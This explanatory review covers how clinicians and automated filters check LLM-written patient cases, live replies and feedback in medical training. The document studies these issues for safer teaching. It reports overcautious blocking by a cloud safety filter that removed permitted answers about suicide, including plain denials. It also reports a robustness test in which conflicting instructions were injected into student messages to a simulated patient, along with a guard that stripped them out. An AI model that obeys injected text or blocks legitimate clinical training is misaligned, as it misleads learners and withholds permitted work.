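# Expert review of AI-generated content in medical training simulations

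## What a review gate guards in clinical training

In medical education, expert review of AI-generated content means that a clinician checks what a language model has written before a student learns from it. Medical schools and training companies now use large language models (LLMs) to write patient cases, play the patients and give students feedback. An LLM is a program trained on an enormous quantity of text to predict which words are likely to come next, and it writes an answer by repeating that prediction. The prose usually reads well and is often right. But this process doesn't look up facts, so a wrong drug dose can appear in the same assured tone as a correct one. Researchers call such output a hallucination, which *Large Language Model–Based Virtual Patient Systems for History-Taking in Medical Education* (Li and Lutfi, 2026) defines as factually incorrect or contextually irrelevant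 content.

Developers can reduce the problem by giving the model a textbook chapter or guideline to work from, but few people who generate teaching material do so. *Generation of Case-Based Materials Using Large Language Models in Health Professions Education* (Zouakia, Szymczak and colleagues, 2026) found that the model worked from a prompt alone in 59 of 72 studies of LLM-written cases, exam questions and simulation scenarios.

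Medical schools used simulated patients before LLMs existed. They hire actors and train them to portray an illness the same way each time, so that students can practise taking a history (asking about symptoms, past illnesses, medicines and family) and talking to worried people without harming real patients through their mistakes. *Effect of Large Language Model–Powered Virtual Standardized Patients on History-Taking* reports that actors are expensive to train and cumbersome to manage, and that teaching at real bedsides does not scale to large classes. Software with prewritten scripts came next, but it was also expensive. Cook, Overgaard and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Patients Using Large Language Models*, cite a survey in which 85% of custom-built virtual patients cost more than $10,000 per case. Their own LLM patient cost an average of 51 cents per conversation with GPT-4.0-Turbo, an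 OpenAI model. From here on, "simulated patient" means a patient that an LLM plays for training, and "actor" means a human actor.

### From generation to display

An LLM can supply the case, live replies, and feedback for such an exercise. The case is the written script behind the patient, including the history, findings, diagnosis, and what the patient may disclose. For example, the patient might be a 54-year-old woman with rheumatoid arthritis who takes methotrexate. A live reply is what the LLM says as the patient while the student is talking to her, such as "My hands take an hour to loosen in the morning." Feedback is the comment or score that the student gets afterwards, such as a note that he never asked about alcohol, which matters with methotrexate.

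A tool may generate only some of these. Cook and colleagues wrote one-page descriptions of a patient with chronic cough and a patient with diabetes, then had a model play the patient and critique the clinician. In *Education Research*, a 2026 neurology teaching study, students questioned simulated patients, and an LLM and expert faculty each wrote feedback on the transcripts.

A review gate is a step at which a human expert must approve, correct or reject AI-generated content before a learner sees it. Clinicians rarely have time to read everything, so an automated filter often checks the content first. This software passes an output, blocks it, or flags it for expert review.

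A model might write that a woman with arthritis takes 15 mg of methotrexate every day. Patients with her disease take the drug once a week, and daily dosing can kill. If the filter checks doses against a reference, it flags the line, and a rheumatologist opens the case to keep, edit or discard it. The tool shows the case to students only after she changes "every day" to "once a week". If the filter had missed the error, she would never have seen it unless the school sends every case to a clinician. Reviewers can also miss errors in the cases they read. A human check is much harder to fit into a live reply, because the student would have to wait while the same steps run.

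### What counts as a fault

A fault is anything in an output that a learner should not see under the reviewing standard, including a harmful omission. What counts as a fault therefore depends on the standard, and published rating forms differ on whether the simulated patient may mention something that is not in the case. This question comes up in almost every conversation, because students ask things that the case's writer never thought of, and the model must either supply a detail or decline.

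*VeriSim* (2026), a framework for stress-testing medical AI with simulated patients, has raters mark whether the patient mentioned a symptom absent from the case, made a medically impossible claim, or revealed the diagnosis. *MentalHospital* (2026), which builds psychiatric patients from health records, likewise counts unsupported symptoms, histories, experiences and causal explanations as hallucinations. *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses* (2026), also on psychiatric interviews, is less strict and lets the patient add details compatible with the source case. Researchers wrote all of these rating forms to test AI systems, and a medical school would need to adapt them.

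The number of faults a review finds can depend heavily on its rule for unscripted content. *Artificial intelligence in perioperative medicine education* describes a test in which investigators put 547 questions to an LLM that played surgical patients from a script. In 79 answers (14.4%), the model added content that was not in the script. The investigators judged none of it inappropriate, but a rule against all unscripted content would have counted all 79 answers as faults. The four faults they did find were answers in which the model said information was unavailable when the script contained it, such as an electrocardiogram result and a ketone level.

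The looser rule is probably better for teaching, since a patient who declines every unscripted question is unrealistic. But it requires more clinical judgement. Adding a sister with breast cancer is harmless in a case about a sprained ankle, but it changes the whole problem in a case about a breast lump. Experts do not always agree on such calls. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, a 2026 scoping review, cites work by Kim and colleagues in which evaluators agreed only moderately on the type of a hallucination and on its clinical risk. A school that wants its reviewers to apply one standard therefore has to write it down first.

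### What a fault does to a learner

The most obvious harm is that a student memorises something false. In the studies that Zouakia and colleagues reviewed, evaluators found wrong treatment recommendations, inappropriate investigations, inconsistent diagnoses and histories missing clinical details. *Perceived Ratings of AI-Generated and Expert-Reviewed vs Clinician-Developed Virtual Cardiology Patient Scenarios* points out that an error in an interactive case can also affect the order and consequences of clinical decisions. For example, a student who orders the right scan and gets back an impossible result may learn to distrust that scan. Schools cannot count on students to complain about such errors, since in one study in the review by Zouakia and colleagues, student satisfaction did not match experts' judgments of the material's accuracy and safety.

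A simulated patient's replies can also contradict the case, or each other. *It Talks Like a Patient, But Feels Different* (2026) lists inconsistent personas and hallucinated clinical details among the threats to training validity. Real patients contradict themselves too, and part of learning to take a history is noticing when they do and working out why. If a simulated patient denies having allergies and later mentions a reaction to penicillin, the student has no way to tell whether the contradiction is a software failure or a clinical clue.

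Some problems lie in how the simulated patient behaves, even when nothing it says is false. Three physicians rated each of the 60 conversations that Cook and colleagues created. They marked the patient as overly agreeable in 31% of the 180 ratings and as easily convinced by the clinician's suggestions in 19%. A student who practises with such a patient may conclude that it is easy to persuade people to change their treatment. Whether this counts as a fault or only as a weak simulation again depends on the standard.

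Stereotyping is harder to see in a single output. Zouakia and colleagues found reports of stereotypical cases and of names that did not match the patient's ethnic background, yet only 8 of the 62 studies that evaluated their material assessed bias. Cook and colleagues saw no bias in any of their conversations, which is mildly reassuring. But a case in which a poor patient skips his medication looks unremarkable alone, and the stereotype becomes visible only when nearly every poor patient in the collection does the same, so finding it requires an audit of the whole set.

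A review gate also guards against dangerous or distressing detail that serves no teaching purpose, such as a precise description of a method of self-harm. Some simulated patients have to say upsetting things, because students need to learn to ask about them and to hear the answers. *Embracing the Future of Medical Education With Large Language Model–Based Virtual Patients* (Zeng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) includes studies in which an LLM plays a child who has survived abuse, and the review by Li and Lutfi covers patients with suicidal thoughts. *Integrating Large Language Models and Metaverse-Related Technologies in Urology Education*, a 2026 viewpoint article, adds that a reply can be fluent and apparently empathic but still clinically misleading or culturally inappropriate. For simulated patients with cancer or sexual health concerns, it recommends that an educator watch the session, correct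 errors and lead the discussion afterwards.

When an LLM drafts a message to a real patient and gets the dose wrong, it may harm one person within hours. The same error in a training case harms no patient that day, but a school can give the case to every student in a year group, and again to the next year's, and students are poorly placed to notice the error. If 200 students work through the methotrexate case and one of them prescribes the daily dose on a ward years later, nobody is likely to trace the error back to the case. However, a teacher who finds the error has time to correct it with the whole class, which an error in care often does not allow.

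How much of this reaches patients is unknown. *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (2026) calls the later danger to care potential, which is accurate because researchers have barely measured how simulated patients affect learning. Of the 23 studies in the review by Zeng and colleagues that tested simulated patients, 5 measured learning objectively.

### How often faults occur

The most cited range of hallucination rates for live replies is 0.31% to 5%, from Li and Lutfi's review of 39 studies of LLM patients for history-taking. The low end comes from a single experiment, in which Liu and colleagues gave a Qwen model further training on medical dialogues and its rate fell from 3.71% to 0.31% in conversations of up to five rounds. Elsewhere in the review, Li and Lutfi credit the 0.31% to GPT-4o, apparently by mistake. They also propose 5% as an acceptable ceiling, but they base it on rates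 that existing systems had already reached, not on any study of harm to learners, and one of those systems, AMIE, plays the doctor rather than the patient.

A 5% hallucination rate per answer could affect most consultations. The perioperative study had about 27 questions per consultation, if each of its four investigators took all five cases. At that length, if errors fall independently, about three in four consultations would contain at least one hallucination. At a rate of 0.31%, about one in twelve would. This conversion is shaky, because Li and Lutfi do not establish that their studies all counted hallucinations per answer.

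The measurement behind the rates is limited. Li and Lutfi found that only 10 to 12 of their 39 studies documented details such as quality control for generated output, and evaluations typically involved 10 to 50 students and 3 to 10 experts. Zeng and colleagues found that 18 of their 23 studies relied on users' own assessments and only 3 used validated tools. Most questions concerned usability, authenticity and how helpful the exercise felt, and evaluators who asked about "errors" meant technical ones. Cook and colleagues considered a "correct" item for their dialogue scale but dropped it because they saw the patient's role as conversing, not delivering knowledge. *The Average Patient* (2026) makes a similar complaint about simulated psychiatric patients, whose evaluators mostly ask whether a transcript looks plausible, which does not establish whether the patient has the right symptoms.

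Experts have given generated cases more attention, but their reviews generally don't yield a fault rate. In the review by Zouakia and colleagues, 56 of 72 studies used expert review, usually with ten or fewer experts. Many of the results are average scores, such as 4.45 out of 5 for scientific accuracy, which could hide one dangerous case among twenty good ones. Saad and colleagues found that 80% of their items met the criteria for medical accuracy, but those items were exam questions built around a case, not scripts for a simulated patient. Most of the models were also old, with only 2 of the 72 studies using the GPT-5 family, so the published figures may be too pessimistic for current systems.

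Buyers of training software may also see marketing from Sketchy, whose product DDx offers expert-reviewed cases, claiming that about 1 in 6 AI-generated cases is inaccurate. The company takes this figure from one 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues in *BMC Medical Education*, but doesn't state how many cases the researchers checked, which model wrote them or which specialty they covered, so the figure is no basis for planning.

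Feedback has the least evidence of the three, and that evidence is not encouraging. Physicians noted factual inaccuracies in the LLM's feedback in 39 of the 180 ratings that Cook and colleagues collected (22%), and in 41 (23%) they noted that it failed to mention important strengths or weaknesses. Because three physicians rated every conversation, the 39 ratings could come from as few as 13 of the 60 conversations or as many as 39. The physicians agreed only slightly on whether the feedback identified the right strengths and weaknesses (0.15, where 1 is perfect agreement). Cook and colleagues attributed the poor reproducibility of their scores mainly to variation in the model's performance rather than to differences among the raters.

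## Choosing what to approve in advance and what to check live

A specialist can take days to review a case before a medical school releases it to students, but a live reply has to appear within seconds. In *Controlled Yet Natural*, Al Owayyed, Denga and Brinkman (2025) tested a simulated child that trains volunteers for a children's helpline. Each reply took 15 to 25 seconds because their server was slow, and the 37 participants mentioned slow replies 16 times in their comments. Few clinicians could review a reply in that time, so holding live replies for review is practical only in special cases.

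The first design decision is therefore how much an expert should settle before the session starts. An expert can approve every sentence the patient may speak, the rules that govern her answers, the case behind them, or nothing. Suppose a student asks the woman with rheumatoid arthritis, who takes methotrexate, whether she drinks. If people wrote every reply, she gives a prepared answer, such as "A glass of wine most nights." If rules choose the reply, she might admit to drinking wine only after the student explains why he is asking, and the LLM words her answer. If an expert approved the case, it includes her wine drinking, and the LLM may add that she prefers red. If the LLM generates everything live, it also makes up whether she drinks.

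### People write every reply

Tech Brew's *A new tool lets medical students practice on AI-powered patients* describes Clinical Reasoning, a McGraw Hill product. Scott Stern, its editor in chief and a professor of medicine at the University of Chicago, said that the AI only interprets the student's question and that people wrote all of the patient's responses. If a student brings up baseball, the patient, Mr. Perry, replies that he isn't much of a fan and asks to get back to his chest discomfort.

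The expert has then approved every word that the patient can say, but the software can still choose the wrong reply to a question. A student might ask Mr. Perry whether his father had heart trouble and get the prepared answer about Mr. Perry's own heart, so the student would learn something false about the case from an approved sentence. LLMs probably make this mistake less often than older software. Al Owayyed and colleagues wrote 12 test messages containing 14 intents (things the trainee was trying to ask or do), and the LLM recognised all 14 while the older program recognised 12. But 12 messages are far too few to estimate an error rate.

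Students lose variety. Those who ask the same thing hear much the same answer, and anyone who asks something the writers didn't foresee gets a deflection.

It is unclear whether Clinical Reasoning still works as Stern described. On an undated disclosure page, *Clinical Reasoning AI Cases*, McGraw Hill says that an LLM drives both the conversation with the patient and the feedback report, and that people write and review the cases. The company mentions a long prompt for generating realistic patient responses, and it answers "No" under "Human in the Loop" because learners receive the model's output instantly. This suggests that people approve the case in advance but the LLM writes the patient's replies live. The company may have changed the product after Stern's interview, or he may have simplified his description. A school that wants fully scripted replies should ask the vendor whether the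 model composes any of the patient's sentences.

### Rules choose the reply and the LLM words it

The helpline study gives a more detailed example of this arrangement and compares it with a fully scripted version. Al Owayyed and colleagues started from Lilobot, a simulated child who contacts the helpline by chat because of bullying at school. The original program matched each trainee message to a known intent, such as asking how something feels, and updated the child's modelled beliefs, for example by raising her trust in the trainee. Rules then selected a reply from a set reviewed by experts, with four wordings for each reply. If the trainee ignored the helpline's five-phase method, which starts with building rapport, the child might leave the chat.

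The newer version keeps the rules and uses a small LLM, Llama 3.2, to interpret messages and write replies. The program gives the LLM the four prepared wordings as examples, along with the trainee's message, the child's character and her current goal, and instructs it to write a reply similar to the examples in tone and structure. An expert who approves the rules and examples therefore approves roughly what the child reveals and when, but not the sentence that the trainee reads. The LLM could still add a detail that no rule provides for, such as a teacher having seen the bullying.

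The developers' "Bypass" leaves a bigger gap. When a message matches no known intent, the LLM gets no examples and writes whatever seems to suit the child. The expert's approval doesn't cover these replies, which appear when a trainee does something the designers didn't expect. The original program used a stock line in that situation, such as asking the trainee to call the school. A school that needs tighter control could go back to the stock line, but the child would sometimes seem not to listen.

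Al Owayyed and colleagues tested what trainees gain from the looser version by having 37 adults, recruited online, chat with both versions for 15 minutes each. Twenty-six preferred the version with the LLM. On a scale from -3 to 3, participants rated its behaviour as more human-like (0.79 against 0.35) but found it only slightly more engaging (2.01 against 1.84). So scripted replies were somewhat less realistic, though not by much in a single short chat. Volunteers who practise for weeks might tire of the stock lines sooner, and the experiment didn't measure whether anyone learned more.

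The same researchers also had four people rate whether individual replies made sense in context, without knowing the source. The LLM's replies averaged 6.30 out of 7 and the prewritten ones 6.28. One rater was an undergraduate medical student and the other three had computer science backgrounds. The researchers did not ask them whether the LLM had kept to the approved content, which a review gate would need to check.

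Mohta, Sethi and colleagues (2026), in *State-Aware Virtual Patient Simulation for Training Psychiatrists in Challenging Clinical Scenarios*, describe a related design, still in progress, that controls what the patient reveals. They say oversharing is one of the most common problems with LLM patients. Each hidden fact in their patient profiles has a condition and a required level of trust. Trust rises when the clinician is considerate and falls when the clinician is dismissive. The program withholds the fact from the LLM that writes the replies until the conversation meets both requirements. This is much safer than giving the LLM the fact and instructing it not to mention it, and an expert can check the list of facts and conditions beforehand.

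However, a separate algorithm in the same system picks one of 672 combinations of the patient's feeling, attitude to the clinician, kind of reply and strength of reaction, and it can keep learning from clinicians' feedback. If a school leaves that learning on, the patient students meet in June may behave differently from the one the expert approved in January.

### An expert approves the case and the LLM improvises

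*MedSimAI* (Hicke, Sewell and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform that three US medical schools used with this arrangement, for 410 students and 1,024 practice conversations. Instructors fill in a template with the patient's demographics, medical history, emotional state and way of talking. The platform turns the template into instructions for OpenAI's GPT-4o and adds instructions to avoid medical jargon and keep the same personality throughout. Instructors can also write the checklist that the platform uses to assess the student.

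The LLM can also draft the case. *Medical Education Case Generator GPT Workflow* (Quiroga Velasquez, 2026), a resource in the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC) collection, uses ChatGPT to produce a structured patient profile, which the user approves and then exports to a conversation service such as Character AI. Human educators remain responsible for teaching, assessment and feedback. Experts usually have to edit such drafts but not start again. *Large Language Model–Based Patient Simulation to Foster Communication Skills* cites a finding by Yanagita and colleagues that 97% of LLM-written cases were usable with minor modifications.

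Approval here covers the facts in the case, but not how the patient expresses them or anything the case doesn't mention. A further problem in the AAMC workflow is that the user approves the profile in one company's product, while an LLM in another company's product generates the patient's replies. Either company can change its model later, and McGraw Hill says its choice of models is subject to change. An approval should therefore record which model played the patient, and the school should retest the case when the model changes.

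A more detailed case leaves the AI patient less to make up. *Robustness of a Large Language Model (LLM)–Based Virtual Patient*, a test with five Japanese history-taking cases, uses a blueprint that lists the patient's complaint, history, and information the patient must not volunteer, such as the diagnosis and certain test results. The case writer also has to decide what the LLM should do when a student asks about something the case doesn't cover. According to AAMCNews' *AI in medical education*, staff at UT Health San Antonio told their AI patient to answer only if it knew the correct answer and not to make up information. Such an instruction reduces invented answers but does not guarantee that they stop.

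The main attraction is that the learner can ask anything and get an answer, but the result isn't always realistic. Students who used MedSimAI complained of technical glitches and unrealistic patients, and some third-year students found the cases much simpler than the ones in their exams. In *Development and expert evaluation of a culturally adapted large language model*, experts who reviewed Malay-speaking simulated patients found incorrect medication terms. They also found that some patients listed all their symptoms at once or used formal medical terms where a real patient would use everyday ones. An expert who had read only the case would have missed these problems, because they arose in the wording of the patients' replies.

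Human players, the alternative to an LLM, also drift from their scripts. In *Simulated patient systems powered by large language model-based AI agents*, 20 medical students talked to an LLM patient and to trained volunteers through the same text interface, without knowing which was which. They rated the LLM's adherence to the script at 4.32 and the volunteers' at 4.08. These ratings are the students' impressions, not a count of departures from the script.

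### What remains after an expert approves the case

The study of surgical patients in *Artificial intelligence in perioperative medicine education* comes closest to measuring this directly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, wrote five cases on blood thinners, fluids, insulin, preventive antibiotics, and urgent medicines for patients who must not eat or drink. An intensive care trainee and a medical education consultant each read the cases, corrected anything that didn't fit medical practice, and added details that a real assessment would need. The investigators then gave the finished scripts to another model, GPT-4o.

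Four anaesthetic trainees questioned the model about each case until they knew enough to make a plan, with no limit on time or questions. The trainee and consultant who had edited the cases then separately reviewed all 547 answers, checking whether the model had answered the question, whether the answer was in the script and, if not, whether it was medically reasonable. They judged 99.3% of the answers appropriate. In the other four, the model withheld information that was in the script.

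Finding no inappropriate fabrication doesn't mean the rate is zero. A common rule of thumb puts the highest plausible rate at about three divided by the number of trials, or roughly 0.5% per answer here. At that rate, about one in seven consultations of 27 questions would contain a fabrication. Even this estimate assumes the answers are independent, but they all came from one model and five cases.

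The investigators had encouraged the model to add details that didn't affect the main medical problem. Most of the published examples from the 79 unscripted answers are harmless, such as a patient having smoked for about 20 years. Others are harder to approve, such as the insulin doses the model invented in the case about managing blood sugar around surgery: 30 units of long-acting insulin at night and 8 units of rapid-acting insulin with meals. The doses are plausible, but a student would plan the patient's treatment from them, and another student might hear different ones.

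In the case about blood thinners, the patient denied having dental crowns, although the examination part of the script recorded one. The evaluators accepted the answer because patients forget old dental work and the model didn't have access to the examination findings when it gave the history. A stricter school might call this a fault, since anaesthetists ask about crowns partly because a breathing tube can dislodge them. Both examples suggest that the expert should make sure the case contains every fact the student's decision depends on, and let the LLM invent the rest.

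Two features of the study probably make the result look better than it is. The evaluators had edited the scripts, so they knew the contents well but weren't independent judges. The questioners were anaesthetic trainees, who asked sensible questions about surgical patients. First-year students may ask stranger ones, and the investigators didn't test how the model would respond to those.

### The LLM generates everything and a teacher reads the transcript

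None of these tools works entirely without expert approval in advance, but any student at home who asks a general chatbot to play a patient with chest pain is using content that no expert has approved. Teachers who read the transcripts later can find faults only after the student has seen them, and only in the transcripts they have time to read.

Schools already study transcripts for other purposes. Laurah Turner of the University of Cincinnati College of Medicine told AAMCNews that students who reached the right diagnosis with an AI patient tended to ask questions throughout, while those who got it wrong tended to move on to tests and examinations before finishing their questions. A teacher looking for that pattern isn't checking drug doses, though they might notice a wrong one.

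The more serious problem is that there is no written case to check anything against. If the patient contradicts herself about an allergy, the teacher can see it but cannot tell the class which answer was right. And no one can fairly tell a student that he missed something, because there was never a list of things to find. The learner gets unlimited variety in exchange, but a school can get most of that variety more safely by having the LLM write many cases and a clinician approve them before use.

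### Feedback and scores

Feedback is easier to review than a live reply because it comes after the conversation. MedSimAI usually delivers it within two to three minutes, but a student could wait until the next day for a clinician to check it if the check is worth the delay.

Takahashi, Shikino and colleagues (2026) argue for releasing AI scores immediately in *AI- vs Human-Based Assessment of Medical Interview Transcripts*. They had two medical students, three residents and two attending physicians interview an LLM-simulated patient with leg weakness. GPT-o1 Pro and GPT-5 Pro each scored every transcript five times on 25 items of the Master Interview Rating Scale, for a maximum of 125 points. Five physicians scored the same transcripts without seeing the AI scores. The average totals were 52.1 for GPT-o1 Pro, 53.2 for GPT-5 Pro and 53.7 for the physicians. A physician took just over 10 minutes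 per transcript, while GPT-o1 Pro took about four and GPT-5 Pro about three.

AI and physician scores were highly correlated, at 0.90 and 0.87, where 1 is a perfect correlation. But the researchers list these as comparisons across the 25 items, and a student cares more about whether their own total is right. Individual totals could differ noticeably between raters. One attending physician got 67.8 from GPT-5 Pro, 58.8 from the physician raters and 55.6 from GPT-o1 Pro.

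Takahashi and colleagues propose an "AI-first, faculty-verified" workflow, in which learners get scores and comments immediately, before any faculty review, and faculty later audit a random subset. They would keep human raters for high-stakes decisions, and they call their results preliminary because the study had seven participants and one case. The physicians also agreed poorly with one another, with a reliability of 0.38 for a single physician and 0.75 for the average of all five. A single auditor who disagrees with a score may well be the one who is wrong, so at least two people should read each audited transcript.

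Larger comparisons have been less favourable to AI scoring. Hicke and colleagues used MedSimAI to rescore 104 exam transcripts that trained raters had already scored on the same scale. Its scores matched the human ones exactly 32.5% of the time and came within one point 64.1% of the time. When they grouped scores as low (1 or 2) or adequate (3 to 5), agreement rose to 87%, which they consider sufficient for low-stakes feedback. That figure may overstate the system's accuracy, since a scorer that marked everything adequate would also agree often if most students did reasonably well. *AI for Clinical Competency Assessment* (Zhang, Daniels and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 21 studies of AI patients in assessment and found mixed results, with moderate to strong agreement in some and inflated scores in others.

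How closely AI scores match an expert's seems to depend a lot on the type of item. Brace, Furman and colleagues (2026), in *How does AI-generated assessment compare to expert assessment in simulation-based experiences*, used the commercial platform SimConverse to assess how students talk to a patient about her weight. Before any student used it, an expert scored 31 trial conversations without seeing the AI's scores, and the team rewrote the scoring instructions where the two disagreed. Agreement was good on 7 of the 11 items in every round of testing. The AI improved on the specific question of whether the student asked if weight loss was a priority. It stayed weaker on three items that depended on the whole conversation, including whether the student accepted the patient's wishes about discussing weight. On that item, the AI gave credit in 66.7% of 30 student transcripts and the expert in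 50%.

Between rounds, Brace and colleagues also made the patient more reluctant to talk about her weight, and agreement on the item about her wishes fell from 0.83 to 0.52. The second round had only 10 conversations, so the drop could be due to chance. Still, a school that edits a case should check the scoring again, because the old instructions may not fit the revised patient.

This favours splitting the feedback. An expert can approve the checklist and scoring instructions in advance, and the tool can then immediately show students which questions they forgot to ask. Comments on empathy or judgement should wait for a clinician's review when a mistake would matter, and a person should decide any grade that affects a student's progress.

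### Matching the arrangement to the stakes

A school can use different arrangements within one tool. For example, the same simulated patient can give a prepared answer about her methotrexate dose and an improvised one about her garden. None of these studies compared all four arrangements, so the table below is an untested judgement based on the evidence.

| Content | Stakes | Arrangement | What the expert does |
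|---|---|---|---|
| Small talk, daily life and personality | Low | LLM improvises within an approved case | Approves the character and reads some transcripts later |
| History for ungraded practice | Low to moderate | LLM improvises within an approved case | Puts every fact that affects the diagnosis or treatment in the case |
| Drug doses, allergies, test results and examination findings | High | People write every reply | Approves the exact wording and tests whether questions bring up the right reply |
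| Patients who disclose suicidal thoughts or abuse | High | Rules choose the reply and the LLM words it, with a stock line when no rule matches | Approves what the patient reveals and when, and watches the session |
| Patients in a graded exam | High | People write every reply | Approves all replies so that every student faces the same patient |
| Improvised classroom demonstration | Low, if a teacher is present | LLM generates everything live | Corrects errors during the session and reads the transcript afterwards |
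| Feedback on which questions a student asked | Low | AI scores immediately | Approves and tests the checklist first, then audits a sample |
| Feedback on empathy or clinical judgement | Moderate | AI drafts the comments | Reviews them before the student sees them |
| Grades that affect a student's progress | High | AI score is advisory at most | Decides the grade, with a second rater |

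## Setting up the automated filter

In most of these arrangements, an LLM writes at least some of what students read, and the automated filter determines which outputs a clinician sees first. Filter sensitivity is the share of faulty outputs the filter flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound outputs it flags. A filter that flags everything has perfect sensitivity but saves no work, so neither number means much without the other.

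### How each type of filter reaches a decision

Suppose the approved case for the woman on weekly methotrexate also says that she sleeps badly because of her arthritis and once had a rash from penicillin. A student asks what medicines she takes and whether any medicine has ever given her a bad reaction. The LLM replies, "I take methotrexate, 15 mg every morning, and I'd kill for a decent night's sleep." This reply has two faults: it gives the dose as daily instead of weekly, and it omits the penicillin rash.

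The simplest filter is a word blocklist. The software searches each output for listed words and phrases and blocks or flags any output that contains one. If "kill" is on the list, the filter flags this reply because of a harmless idiom. It does not flag the dose, because "every morning" is an ordinary phrase. Blocklists are fast and almost free, and anyone can see why they flagged something. They work best for wording that must never appear, such as the name of the diagnosis in a history-taking exam. Even then, "a clot on my lung" gets past a list that contains only "pulmonary embolism".

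Cloud companies that host LLMs usually run their own content filter. This is typically a classifier, a model trained on labelled examples to score text in categories such as self-harm, violence and sexual content. If the score reaches a set level, the platform withholds the text. The filter can check the prompt, the LLM's answer, or both. A classifier takes the whole sentence into account, so it would probably pass the remark about sleep. It would also pass the dose, because wrong doses aren't among its categories.

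A claim check compares the reply with the approved case. It splits the reply into single claims, usually with the help of an LLM. There are three here: she takes methotrexate, she takes 15 mg every morning, and she sleeps badly. The software then labels each claim as supported by the case, contradicted by it or absent from it. The daily dose contradicts the case, so the filter flags the reply and can show the reviewer the conflicting line. But the check only covers what the patient said, so it misses the penicillin that she left out. It also needs an approved case, so for the first draft of a case, a school would have to supply some other reference, such as a drug formulary.

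An LLM judge receives the reply, the case, the student's question and a rubric, which is a list of criteria with a description of each score. The rubric might ask whether the reply agrees with the case, answers the question and sounds like a patient. The judge scores the reply on each criterion, and the filter flags any reply that falls below a chosen mark. The judge should catch the dose. It might also catch the missing penicillin through the criterion about answering the question, but judges turn out to be poor at catching this kind of fault. They can, however, apply criteria that no list of words or facts can express.

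A school can run all four, starting with those that use the fewest resources. The platform's filter usually runs even if the school doesn't want it, and it can cause new faults in clinical training.

### Why general-purpose filters suit clinical training badly

A general-purpose filter blocks certain subjects, which is a problem when a student needs to practise asking about suicide.

*The Average Patient* tested this by accident. The researchers were comparing the questionnaire answers of 17 models with those of real people, mainly to see how little simulated patients vary, and they had to account for the answers that their cloud platform's filter removed. In the main experiments, the filter blocked 75 of 27,785 prompts (0.27%). Of those 75, 68 came from one small group of prompts, in which OpenAI models played a mildly depressed patient and were warned not to exaggerate. For each of the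 five models affected, the filter blocked 13 or 14 of the 50 prompts in that group. It blocked none of the depression prompts that described severe illness. The prompts within the group differed only in question order, so the same content could pass in one order and fail in another.

The 0.27% figure also excludes a later experiment with a questionnaire on eating disorders. In that experiment, the filter blocked 53 to 58 of 450 prompts (about 12% to 13%) for each OpenAI model, and up to about 20% for the more severe patients.

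The filter did worse in interviews, where a scripted interviewer asked each simulated patient about nine symptoms of depression, including thoughts of death or self-harm. When Llama-3.3 played patients from a prompt that gave only the severity of their depression, the filter removed the answer to the suicide question in 78.8% of the interviews. The researchers then tested denials directly, and the filter blocked all four that repeated the wording of the question, along the lines of "No, I have never had thoughts of hurting myself", and passed all four that didn't name the subject. So a simulated patient who had never been suicidal could not say so explicitly. The filter removed no answers from the other six models in the interviews, so a school that tests the filter with one model learns little about how it will work with another.

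These are counts of what the platform blocked, and no clinician rated whether each block was justified. For the denials, though, it's hard to see how any block could have been justified.

A student who asks a simulated patient about suicidal thoughts and gets a blank screen or a stock apology may conclude that asking was a mistake. That is arguably worse than learning a wrong dose, because clinicians who avoid the question miss patients at risk. Before launch, a school should test every psychiatric case with at least one conversation in which the patient discloses suicidal thoughts and one in which she denies them. It should try several wordings of each and count the missing answers. If any are missing, the school can ask the provider to relax the self-harm setting, move to another model or platform, or use prepared replies that bypass the filter. It then needs its own narrower check that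 flags descriptions of self-harm methods but not every mention of suicide.

### Whether the patient still answers usefully

A guard can also look effective because the patient is no longer useful. *Robustness of a Large Language Model (LLM)–Based Virtual Patient* gives the clearest example. The study ran 100 interviews under each of six conditions, asking the same ten questions each time, with GPT-4o-mini playing the patients in five Japanese cases. Automatic pattern matching scored how faithfully the patient reproduced the case (from 0 to 1), what share of the expected facts the patient gave in answer to the right question, and how often the patient revealed something that should have been held back, such as the diagnosis. No clinician rated the transcripts.

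With ordinary questions, fidelity was 0.947 and the patient gave 94.6% of the expected facts, but she also leaked withheld information about 0.60 times per interview. When text that conflicted with her instructions was added to the student's messages, leaks fell to 0.03 per interview, the lowest rate in the study. But fidelity fell to 0.098 and she gave only 7.7% of the expected facts, because she had largely stopped presenting the case. She never refused a question in any condition, so someone monitoring only leaks and refusals would have ranked the patient as safest when she had largely stopped working.

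A simple guard that stripped out the conflicting text before it reached the model restored fidelity to 0.945, but the leaks also returned, at 0.61 per interview. This is unsurprising, since the guard cleans the student's input and the leaks happen even when that input is ordinary. The study concludes that leak counts make sense only alongside fidelity and coverage, and that a guard has to prevent early disclosure while preserving the script and keeping the conversation going.

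A school that compares two filters on the patient's replies should likewise report how many expected facts students could still elicit under each, as well as the faults each one stopped. To catch leaks, a claim check could compare every reply with the list of withheld items in the case blueprint. Keeping the facts from the LLM until the student has earned them, as Mohta and colleagues do, is safer still.

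### Splitting the work between checks

Checking for a wrong dose and checking for a humiliating comment require different standards, so some recent systems assign these checks to separate models. *ClinTutor-R1* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, a tutor, developed in a simulator, that questions groups of students on simulated ward rounds. A "Specialist" model checks the medical facts in the tutor's draft guidance, and a "Safety" model checks the draft for unsafe, unethical or biased communication. If either model rejects the draft, the tutor revises it in response to the objection.

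GPT-4.1 scored the tutor's conversations, three medical education experts rated 100 of them, and 200 medical students used the tutor and rated it. He and colleagues report that it beat the model they started from by more than 20%, that the experts rated it above OpenAI's o3, and that the students gave it the highest average rating. These ratings measure the teaching, so they don't show how many errors the two checking models caught or how many sound drafts they sent back.

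A review gate could use a rule from their training method. A judge model scored each of the tutor's outputs on several criteria, but failing a critical one, such as medical safety, overrode the total and brought a large penalty. Without such a rule, an output that recommends a dangerous dose can still pass because it scores well on tone and structure.

*CareGuardAI* (Nasarian, Neog and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar rule to medical questions from patients. A small model sorts the question by type of risk and can ask about missing details such as pregnancy. GPT-4o-mini then writes an answer, and two LLaMA-3.1 models, rather than clinicians, score it for clinical safety risk and hallucination risk. The system releases the answer only if both scores are 2 or lower, and otherwise revises or blocks it. Nasarian and colleagues report that the system did better than GPT-4o-mini alone on three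 benchmarks of safety and hallucination.

The whole process averages about 13.8 seconds per question. That is nearly as slow as the simulated child on the helpline, so it would suit feedback better than live replies.

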